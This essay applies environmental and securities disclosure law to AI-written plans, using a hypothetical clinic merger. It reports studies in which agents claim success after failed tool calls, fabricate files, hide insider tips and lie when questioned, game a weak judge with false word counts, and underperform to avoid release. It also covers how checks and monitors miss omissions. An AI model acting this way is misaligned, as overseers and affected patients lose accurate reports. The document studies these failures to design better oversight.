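The developer of one dam predicted that lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to spawn, would get past the wall by crossing the land beside it, but the wall's design stopped them. Managers had been told to watch for this problem. When they saw the fish fail, they smoothed the wall's sharp corners and installed a mesh to guide the fish, and monitoring then showed that they got through. Making the prediction led to changes that helped the fish, even though the prediction was wrong.

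Companies sometimes improve their plans before approval. A mineral sands plant had given off bad smells since its first stage opened. During the environmental review for the second stage, the company proposed better pollution control for both stages, and after the expansion there were only occasional complaints. The review may not have been the only reason, because the company's neighbours were already angry. Still, 95% of the protective measures in the six projects first appeared in documents written before development began, so few were improvised after something went wrong.

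Audits cannot easily detect such changes because the published statement forecasts the effects of the revised project. If an engineer moved a road away from the wells after reading an early draft, the final statement would correctly predict no effect on the wells, and an auditor would simply record an accurate forecast. Audits also miss projects that agencies abandoned because the review looked bad. Culhane's sample, for example, included only proposals that agencies had carried out.

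In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Corps of Engineers. He argued that NEPA gave their environmental specialists more influence over designs because colleagues knew that outsiders would read the impact statements. That influence could plausibly lead to better projects, but the effect is hard to quantify. Cashmore et al. (2004) still described the practical outcomes of environmental assessment as largely uncertain.

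Measuring the improvement would require the designs that agencies discarded, which they seldom publish. A developer of an AI system can easily store every draft of a plan. Comparing the first and last drafts of the hospital plan would show whether the judge's scoring had led the system to keep the night clinic open or only to stop mentioning its closure.

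## Experiments on language models that judge and report

Auditors can't count harms that nobody wrote down, but an experimenter who deletes a sentence from a document knows what is missing and can test whether a language model notices.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave each model an original document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The model had both versions, so an ordinary file-comparison program would have got every answer right.

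They used the F1 score, which penalises a model both for overlooking missing lines and for naming lines that are still there. Suppose ten lines are missing and a model names eight lines, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 score is

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 67%

The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. None of the openly available models did better than 41%.

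The three models Fu and colleagues tested found inserted lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. On deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on software changes.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer relates pieces of text through a mechanism called attention, which matches each piece against labels, called keys, that the model computes for the text it is given. A deleted line has no key, so attention can't match anything to it. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker would also help if the model had only lost track of its position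 in the text.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least with poems and numbers. If the same is true of plans, a plan that leaves out one harm would be harder to catch than one that leaves out ten.

The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. But the gap between additions and omissions also appears in a 2026 study with newer models and a more realistic task.

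### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Developers often check the notes with a language-model judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges notice omissions, and the judge that their own firm runs did badly.

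They first needed notes with nothing missing. They checked 98 notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript, with an average of about 7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 11 in the other. So they built their answer key from the transcripts:

1. A language model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing the note, and three model critics checked the list.
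2. The researchers used the list to correct and complete the note.
3. They made a copy of the note with a single error, either by removing a fact or by adding or altering one.
4. For removals, a panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

The result was 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a removed fact and 202 with an added or altered one. Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes repeat information. The panel rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, so the researchers also included notes in which a fragment or full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere.

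The researchers tested eight simple judges, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often each judge scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. The judges' rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

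In practice a hospital has only one version of each note, with no clean version to compare it with. The judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect notes, a difference that chance could explain. Two others flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also almost a third of the perfect ones.

A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap on the pairs. One version caught about a fifth of the notes with omissions at a low false-alarm rate, so newer or different models may do better on single notes. Doctors may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions and false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

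### Better instructions and more thinking

The firm had told the judge in its prompt that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%. That is a useful gain, though the judge flagged 12.1% of the perfect notes under every wording of the prompt.

The researchers also tried software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompt for the simple judge improved the score on new consultations by 0.004, far less than the random variation between runs. Asking the judge eight times instead of once helped slightly with pairs but not with single notes.

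These judges had to answer without extended reasoning, so their scores could understate their ability. When Fox and colleagues let a simple judge reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of pairs. Its score on added and altered content also rose, and the gap between the two scores widened, though that comparison rests on only 20 such pairs.

### Presence checks

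Fox and colleagues argue that a judge can point to a false statement in a note but has nothing to point to when a fact is missing. A *presence check* avoids this problem by giving the judge one named fact to look for in the text, so the judge doesn't have to think of what might be missing.

The researchers built a pipeline around such checks. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity, leaving about 38 facts. The judge then checks the note for each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The prompt-rewriting software had already produced a prompt with a similar procedure, telling the judge to list the facts and then check them one by one. That prompt failed when the judge had no room to reason but worked once the researchers gave it room.

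| Judge | Score on pairs with omissions | Flawed notes flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge on pairs | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best simple yes/no judge | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline of presence checks | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with room to reason | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but only the pipeline identifies the missing fact. The prompt just produces a score below 10.

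When the researchers gave a simple judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. The researchers attribute about a third of the gain to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts.

An overall score may do so badly because it gives every fact the same weight. If a note omits one of 38 facts, its coverage falls by only 2.6 percentage points, even if the missing fact is a dangerous allergy. On one set of notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while averaging the same verdicts into a coverage score caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. A judge that gives a plan one overall mark could miss a serious harm in the same way.

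Even the better methods miss most omissions. Suppose 300 notes in 1,000 have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 74 of them, along with 19 of the 700 perfect notes, so roughly 80% of its flags would be correct. But 226 of the 907 notes it didn't flag would also have an omission. That is 25%, compared with 30% before the check, so passing is only weak evidence that a note is complete.

Both methods missed almost all omissions when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions lose the least information, but the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a busy doctor might not look. The pipeline was also poor at spotting false statements, so it would need a second judge for those.

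Performance changed on 261 notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those notes probably had omissions that the review had missed. After the researchers adjusted the prompt's threshold, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

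The pipeline might also have an unfair advantage, because it lists facts from a transcript much as the researchers did to build the test. Fox and colleagues reply that a checker with different prompts did about as well on the pairs. They also showed a physician ten cases in which the pipeline and a simple judge disagreed. The physician, who didn't know which judge had given which verdict, sided with the pipeline in all ten. But the physician was one of the researchers, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

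### A plan has no transcript

When a judge reads a clinical note, the consultation is over and a transcript records what the doctor and patient said. A plan's consequences haven't happened yet, so the pipeline's first step, listing the facts, has no equivalent record to draw on.

The health authority could supply part of the missing information by giving the judge the clinics' opening hours. The judge could then list the fact that one clinic opens at night and check whether the plan mentions it. But a plan could mention the opening hours without saying that 1,200 patients will lose night care. Somebody has to work out that harm from the hours, the merger and the distance to the nearest alternative before a judge can check for it. A fixed list of required subjects, as in securities and environmental law, could also give the judge things to check.

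General knowledge could help a judge of plans notice omissions. A capable model might know that clinic mergers often reduce opening hours, whereas no amount of medical knowledge reveals that a particular patient mentioned an allergy. The clinical study can't show how much general knowledge would help, but it does show that judges often miss an omission even when the missing fact is in a document they have just read.

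### Agents that report success after failing

The proposers in the next experiments are AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 ordinary tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. In some, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but the tool for reading files didn't work. An honest agent would report the failure, or at least disclose that its answer came from somewhere else.

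The researchers compared the agent's final report with the record of what it had done. They counted a report as deceptive if it made the task look successful when the record showed a failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. A guess counted as honest if the agent labeled it as a guess.

When the file reader was broken, agents didn't report the failure in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of cases. In other tasks, a readable file with a similar name sat in the same folder, and 90% of the time GLM-4.5 used it without telling the user. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it and reported that the download had worked.

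Most of these cases are closer to half-truths than to pure omissions. If someone asks an agent for an answer from a file and gets one, they will assume the agent read the file.

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the deception by changing the agents' instructions, with only limited success. They also found that strict output formats made it more frequent. An agent that has to choose between options A and D may have nowhere to mention a broken tool. This suggests that the format, not the agent, causes some of the failures to report problems, so the same model might answer more honestly if it had space to report them.

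### Agents that hide their reasons

An agent can also accurately report what it did while concealing why. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that manages a company's investments and receives a secret tip about a merger. Trading on the tip would be insider trading. The agent decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger in advance. It has no instructions to use the tip or to hide it.

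The researchers tested seven openly available models under various instructions and pressures. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. When they did, 90.8% of their reports concealed or misrepresented its role, and 96.5% of the agents that had filed such reports kept up the deception when the manager asked. The overall rate of sustained deception was therefore

0.354 × 0.908 × 0.965 = 31%

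In teams of three agents, the rate was 62%, mainly because the teams traded on the tip almost twice as often. The figures don't separate agents that left out the tip from those that lied about it, so they don't measure how common pure omission was. But they give little reason to hope that asking the proposer about an omission will expose it. The manager, like the underwriters' lawyers in *BarChris*, asked a sensible question and had only the answer to rely on.

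Training reduced sustained deception much more than questioning did. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. Each model then wrote its own answers while a small, honesty-trained model guided its choice of words. Sustained deception fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. It is encouraging that the models applied their honesty training in a new setting, but the test used only one simulation and a language model graded the results.

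The agents in the insider trading simulation had no good reason to keep their secret, but those in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) did. Each agent represented an employee in a discussion about who would work on which task. Two employees wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them, and had asked that nobody pass this on. Only one of the two could avoid him, and another agent kept asking for reasons.

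Among the agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 either made false claims, for example about who was better suited to a task, or gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The second tactic is very close to a half-truth. Some agents declined to explain instead, but that usually left the tasks unassigned.

How much the agents disclosed depended heavily on their instructions. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed the real reason, but only 1% did when strongly instructed to protect personal information. Similarly, in the hospital case, if the health authority told its AI system to keep patient data confidential, the system might also leave out the number of patients who would lose night care, even though that number identifies nobody.

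### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report its own failures. The model first answers the user and then writes a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep that reward and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

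OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those (0.044/0.20).

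In another experiment, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the relative difficulty of the two tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, its answer is more likely to be accepted if it tries the trick. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating gives its confession a better chance than lying.

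This reasoning works best when the model confesses to a specific fault. A judge can easily check an admission that a sentence has 14 words instead of 12. If the confession claims that nothing is wrong, the judge has to examine the whole answer, which for a plan means searching for omissions again.

OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but a confession could still fail to reveal the harm in the hospital plan. If the AI system never worked out that patients would lose night care, it would have nothing to confess. Even if it had worked this out, nobody instructed it to preserve night care, so it could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the questions in a confession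 without raising problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Their follow-up also found one test in which training seemed to make confessions worse. The test gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would prevent its release. In most cases counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid a high score.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, tested only on a small scale, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The method also depends on a confession having no effect on the reward for the answer, a condition that would be hard to meet if confessions were used to approve plans. A health authority that read a confession about night care would probably reject the plan. If the developer then kept only the drafts that won approval, it would favour drafts whose confessions reported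 no problems, including some that had left problems out.

### AI drafts of environmental impact statements

AI systems may soon write many of the documents that environmental law requires. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues from a US government laboratory and OpenAI tested how well AI agents can do this. They worked with 19 experts to build 102 tasks from published environmental impact statements. For each task, an expert specified what a section should contain, supplied the source documents and wrote a marking scheme. AI agents then drafted the section.

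Three language models scored each draft from 1 to 5, using the expert's marking scheme and the published section as a guide. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 3.75. It scored 4.54 for clarity but 3.47 for accuracy, and the other agents also scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. A judge that relies on how well a draft reads may overrate one that is clear but inaccurate.

Experts checked the scores on 25 of the tasks. Like the models, they rated Claude Code best, but they put Gemini CLI ahead of Codex CLI, whereas the models scored Codex CLI higher. For each task and agent, the experts mainly saw the draft that the models had scored highest, so their check is weak evidence on whether the models had marked down a better draft, such as one more open about a harm.

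The published section is useful for finding facts that a draft left out, like the transcript in the clinical study. But an agency wrote that section, so if the agency had overlooked a spawning ground on a pipeline's route, a draft without it could still get full marks. The experts also told the agents what to cover, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would think of an important subject unprompted.

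OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents could save experts one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. It also warns that when source documents are incomplete or out of date, models may not point this out unless told to. The 1986 rule on missing information required agencies to say when information was missing. An agency that drafts with AI would now have to put that requirement in its prompt, since no government-wide regulation contains it.

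### Training a proposer against the check

None of these experiments trains a proposer against a judge that checks for omissions. In the clinical study, the prompt-rewriting software changed the judge but not the notes. OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge comes closest because the model learned from the judge's scores, but that judge checked whether the model followed instructions about sentence length.

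The difference could be large, because a clinical note with a deleted fact doesn't adapt to the judge, whereas companies changed their wording once software began to score their filings. If a judge only checked whether a plan mentioned night care, an AI system might learn to write that "night-time provision will reflect the new arrangements". The plan would pass without disclosing that the night clinic was closing. A stricter judge could check whether the plan states how many patients will lose night care, but whoever wrote that check would already have to suspect that some patients would lose it.

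## Which disclosure rules carry over to AI plans

Legal scholars borrowed from environmental law for AI before language models could write useful plans. In 2017 Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments publish an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statement, before they adopt software that predicts crime. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and three co-authors at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a similar assessment for public agencies that use automated decisions. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that companies write "human impact statements" about their own systems, since legislators seemed reluctant to act.

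Canada and China later required assessments of this general kind. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examines a completed Canadian form for a tool that assesses employee reviews. The form began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to explain the answers. China asks for short written answers. Two researchers read a partly published filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. A reader would have learned very little from either document, though one form and one filing can't show how most assessments turn out.

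In all these schemes a human organisation describes an AI system, whereas in the hospital case an AI system describes a merger. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) comes closer to the hospital case because it starts from the law on human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, who act for someone else (the principal). Human agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know or should know, if the facts are material to their duties or they know that the principal would want them. In a dispute, the agent has to show that they disclosed enough.

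Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), this duty covers pure omissions. A human planner who had the clinics' opening hours and said nothing about the night patients would probably breach it. Kolt points out that nobody can reliably establish what a model knows. The words "should know" partly avoid that problem, because a court could work out what the opening hours implied without looking inside the model. But the planner owes the duty to the health authority, so the patients could not enforce it.

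California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines a list of required disclosures with a ban on misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They must also send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper (2025), it exempts statements that were both in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Honest belief alone is therefore not enough, just as it stopped being enough for British directors in 1890.

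These duties fall on developers. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the harm a developer's model could contribute to, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a developer must report a model's deception as an incident only if it increases catastrophic risk. The act doesn't govern what a model writes in a plan to merge two clinics. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

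### A fixed list and a blank that counts

Itemised disclosure worked in securities law because the list was written before anyone knew what any particular company had to hide, and because omitting a material item broke the law regardless of what else the company wrote. Both conditions can hold for an AI proposer. The health authority can add a line for "services withdrawn" to its form years before any system proposes a merger, and ordinary software can send back any plan that leaves the line blank before a judge reads it. The line also gives the judge a specific item to check for.

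Counting omissions against the proposer may work better when machines review the plans than it did with human readers. Unravelling, in which people disclose even bad news because silence would look worse, failed in laboratory experiments mainly because readers didn't treat silence as a bad sign. The authority doesn't need suspicious readers if its software rejects any plan with a blank, however many plans it has already checked.

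The AI system's easiest response is to write "none". Even that is better than an omission, because a reviewer can check it against the opening hours. The authority should accept "none" only if the system names the records it compared. It should accept "unknown" only if the system states what information is missing, as the 1986 rule on missing information required. Otherwise the system could write "unknown" to avoid disclosing anything. A log of the files the system opened would let a reviewer reject "unknown" when one of those files contained the answer.

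The list's weakness is the same as in securities law. It covers only the subjects that its author thought of.

### Whose harm counts

The investor's standard of materiality works fairly well in securities law because investors are the people the law is meant to protect. An AI plan will rarely harm the people who read it, so the environmental standard, which covers outsiders, is the better model.

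An AI system loyal to the health authority would not necessarily fill this gap. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to act for one party against an opponent, for example in bargaining over rent. The reward for these exchanges was task success minus half of a leakage score, which measured how much exploitable private information the opponent could recover. This is sensible for bargaining, and the secrecy covers only facts that an opponent could exploit. But the reward does not account for people outside the bargain, so this training alone would not particularly encourage a system to report harm to the night patients.

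Someone also has to decide how much harm is enough to report. Fox and colleagues, who tested judges on clinical notes, had two advanced models grade the importance of the same facts without guidance. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Part of the improvement may come from the change of models, but different systems would probably give different answers if they were told only to report "material" harms.

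People may disagree with the grades even when there is a rubric. A physician on the team regraded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, and agreed on only one at first and on six after seeing more context, though all ten seemed clinically important. The authority would do better to write thresholds that need less judgement, such as a service ending for more than 50 patients, or any patient having to travel 30 minutes further for urgent care.

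### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose approval of a plan is worth *g* to the proposer, and honest disclosure of a harm leads to rejection, which is worth nothing. A review catches an omission with probability *q*. A proposer who is caught loses the approval and pays a penalty *P*. Leaving out the harm is then worth

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qP*

This is negative, so that honesty pays better, only if

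*P* > *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Nobody has measured *q* for AI plans, so these figures from the clinical notes are only illustrative. The pipeline of presence checks caught 24.6% of omissions, which would require a penalty above 3.1*g*. The single prompt that allowed reasoning caught 36.9%, which would require a penalty above 1.7*g*. If approval were worth $1 million to a developer, the penalties would have to exceed about $3.1 million and $1.7 million.

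Detection rates for plans could be much lower, because the notes came with a transcript and nobody had written them to get past the check. Fu and colleagues warn that even their test, which gave models the complete original beside the shortened copy, may overstate how well models notice omissions in realistic settings. If a review caught only 5% of omissions, the penalty would have to exceed 19*g*. A $1 million fine with a 24.6% chance of detection would deter omissions worth up to about $326,000, a small sum for a large AI developer.

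A heavy penalty also falls on honest proposers when the review makes mistakes. Let *f* be the probability that the review wrongly flags a complete plan. Its proposer then loses the approval and pays the penalty, at an expected cost of *f*(*g* + *P*). At the smallest penalty that deters omissions, *g* + *P* equals *g*/*q*, so the cost is

(*f*/*q*) × *g*

| Check, as tested on clinical notes | Omissions caught (*q*) | Complete notes flagged (*f*) | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest proposer |
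|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, critical facts only | 24.6% | 2.7% | 3.1*g* | 0.11*g* |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.7*g* | 0.17*g* |
| Pipeline, critical and lesser facts | 59.0% | 35.7% | 0.7*g* | 0.61*g* |

The last check catches the most omissions and needs the lightest penalty, but honest proposers would lose 61% of the value of approval, and many would stop submitting plans. The pipeline caught 51.7% of the commercial notes with a verified omission, but with its apparent false-alarm rate of 22.4%, the loss to honest proposers would be 0.43*g*, or less if some of those flags were correct.

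The authority could have a person confirm each flag before imposing a penalty. Under the optimistic assumption that this person cleared nine in ten false alarms and no real omissions, the costs in the table would fall by nine tenths.

It could also make honesty worth something. If a proposer who disclosed the harm could still get a conditional approval worth *h*, the penalty would only have to exceed

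[(1 − *q*)*g* − *h*]/*q*

With *q* at 24.6% and a conditional approval worth half as much as a full one, the necessary penalty falls from 3.1*g* to about 1.0*g*. If the conditional approval were worth more than 75.4% of a full one, no penalty would be necessary. For example, the health authority might approve the merger on condition that one site stays open at night. That is easier than collecting a fine three times the value of the plan, and it keeps most of the reduction in the queue.

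### Who would pay

The calculation applies to a proposer with money to lose. An AI model has no assets, and Kolt notes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison would not deter them. A model built to care about its own money could be worse, because it would have a reason to put its interests before the user's.

A developer can imitate a penalty in training, for instance by giving the model a reward of 1 for an approved plan and −3.1 for an omission that the review catches. Because training penalizes only the omissions that are caught, the model may learn wording that the review misses instead of learning to disclose harms. That would lower *q* and make the penalty too small.

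Choosing among drafts causes a similar problem, even without training. Suppose a developer has three drafts that all omit the loss of night care, and each has an independent 24.6% chance of being flagged. At least one will pass 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.246³). With thousands of drafts, one would almost certainly pass unless they all had the same detectable fault. Developers must therefore not be able to test drafts on the check that decides approval.

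The fine has to fall on a developer or on the organisation that uses the system, since they choose the model, the records it reads and how it picks a draft. It should cover harms that were evident from those records, whether or not the system identified them. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues observe in *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant of the harm their systems do, because they can be liable for failing to act on dangers they know about.

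Underwriters made useful gatekeepers because they could demand a company's contracts and stood to lose their own money if they didn't. A second language model can assist a gatekeeper but not replace one, because it has no money to lose and sees only the records that someone gives it. Kolt considers AI monitors a promising way to oversee agents that work too fast for people to follow, but warns that the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents.

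The gatekeeper rule can still carry over if a person or firm signs for the plan, has the right to see everything the AI system saw, and is liable for failing to look. For example, an outside auditor might have to compare the clinics' opening hours before and after the merger. Personal liability suits a few consequential plans better than many small ones, because no auditor can investigate thousands of plans a week. If she checked one plan in ten and found 90% of the omissions in those, *q* would be only 9% and the penalty would have to exceed 10*g*.

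### Comments and alternatives

Public comment carries over well because outsiders can know things that the proposer doesn't, whether the proposer is a person or an AI. If a plan would close a clinic, for example, a nurse who works there knows who comes in at 3 a.m.

Commenters also need a way to compel a response. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an impact assessment holds a developer to account only if the public can challenge the regulator as well as the developer, as people do when they take an agency to court over an EIS. They also find that US courts often don't recognise the harms that algorithms cause. People affected by an AI plan may therefore have nowhere to take a complaint. The health authority could partly make up for this by withholding approval until someone independent of the proposer has answered every substantive comment.

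The number of comments might be a problem. Mehta and colleagues found that a 1977 environmental impact statement for an oil store in a Texas salt dome needed only fifteen pages for its comments and the agency's responses, while a 2020 statement reported about 59,000 comments. A language model could sort that many for little money, but people could also use one to write that many. The authority could then turn each distinct concern into a presence check. For example, the nurse's comment would become a check on whether the revised plan states where patients will go at night. Public comment doesn't suit an AI agent that makes a purchase every few seconds, because nobody could comment in time.

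An AI system can easily write alternatives, but they may be nearly identical, as the Forest Service's two land exchanges were. The authority should therefore specify two of the alternatives itself: leaving both clinics as they are, and shortening the queue without withdrawing any service.

The rule on alternatives should also require a table with the same rows for every option. A row for opening hours would show a night service under both alternatives to the merger and none under the merger itself. Readers would see the loss even if the AI system had never recognised it as a harm. This makes the rule one of the most useful to borrow, but AI plans should not copy the version in current US law, which lets the sponsor's goals limit the options.

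### Whole projects and forecasts

Segmentation could be easier for an AI agent than for a pipeline company, because agents often request approval one step at a time. An agent might propose a single booking list in March, moving the night staff in May and closing the building in July. A judge with no memory of the earlier plans would see each proposal as a modest change.

The courts' test of independent utility, which is whether each part of a project would be worth doing without the others, still works for AI plans. Few managers would move a clinic's night staff to one that closes at six unless they expected the first clinic to shut. Finding related plans should also be easier than in environmental review. If the authority keeps every plan in one register, software can list all the plans that affect the same clinic within a year. The register won't help if related plans come from separate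 organisations that don't share them.

An authority can make forecasts testable by refusing any plan whose forecasts lack a quantity, a date or a way of measuring the result. "Waiting times will improve" would fail, while "the average wait will fall from 50 days to 35 within six months" would pass. A developer can then use each result to correct the system that made the forecast.

Somebody still has to collect the results. A plan can also include a precise forecast of the queue but none of night care, so the authority has to require a forecast for each item on its list, including the number of patients who will lose a service.

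### Running the proposer again

A health authority can have an AI system write its plan again with no memory of the submitted version, which the SEC can't do with a company and its prospectus. Suppose, as in the earlier example of selection, that nine in ten of the system's drafts mention the loss of night care and the developer submits one that doesn't. A reviewer who ran three fresh drafts from the same records would find the loss mentioned in at least one of them 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). Software could then list every harm that appears in a fresh draft but not in the submitted plan.

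Rerunning is a strong remedy for selection but a much weaker one for training. If training against the judge had reduced the share of drafts that mention the loss to one in 20, the reviewer would need 45 drafts for a 90% chance of finding it. If no draft ever mentioned the loss, further runs would be useless.

New runs can also reveal optimistic forecasts. If the submitted plan forecasts an average wait of 35 days and the median of 50 new forecasts is 44 days, the developer has probably picked an unusually optimistic draft.

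A reviewer can also question the system as often as she likes. Asking it directly what a plan omits may achieve as little as the manager's question did in the insider trading simulation. It might work better to ask a new session, which has the clinic records but not the plan, a factual question such as which patients use the second clinic after 8 p.m. Asking a judge the same question again is less useful. The simple judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, and on one set of notes, three runs of the pipeline all wrongly flagged the same note.

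A developer that learns its system tends to omit withdrawn services can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas securities regulators have to change the habits of thousands of companies. But the authority should keep some of its checks secret and change them from time to time, so that the developer can't train the system just to pass them.

### The hospital plan under these rules

Suppose the authority adopts these rules and the AI system submits the same merger plan. Software returns the plan because the line for withdrawn services is blank. The system resubmits it with "none" on that line and cites the opening hours. A presence check of the merged clinic's hours then shows no night service, because the only clinic open at night has gone. The authority rejects the entry, and its staff use patient records to count the 1,200 people affected.

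Not every rule would have helped.

| Rule | Effect on the hospital plan | Would it expose the loss of night care? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading statements | The plan has no statement about night care to correct | No |
| Required line for withdrawn services, with blanks rejected | Produces a disclosure, or a "none" that the records refute | Yes, if someone checks the entry |
| Materiality based on harm to patients | Makes the loss reportable once someone finds it | Not by itself |
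| Penalty for omissions | Gives the developer a reason to look for the loss | Not by itself |
| Liable auditor | Compares the clinics' hours before signing | Yes, with access to the records |
| Comments that need an answer | A nurse or patient can raise the loss | Probably, if they hear about the plan |
| Specified alternatives | Show a night service under every option except the merger | Yes, if the table includes opening hours |
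| One review for the whole project | Adds nothing, because one plan already covers the merger | No |
| Forecasts that someone can check | Night visits fall to zero after the merger | Too late, unless the form requires a forecast of lost services |

A less obvious harm would get past more of these rules. For example, ambulance crews might also use the clinic that is due to close to restock at night, and would take longer to reach the next patient if they couldn't. The form has no line for ambulance supplies, and no one could infer the arrangement from the opening hours. An auditor would have no particular reason to ask about it, and the table of alternatives would have no row for it. The crews could raise it in a comment. A fresh draft might also include it, but only if the system had records of the restocking.

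### Boilerplate and paralysis

A longer form could fill up with generic warnings, as companies' risk factors do, or stop good plans along with bad ones, as decade-long permit disputes can. Delay also harms patients, who stay in the queue while the authority argues over a harmless merger.

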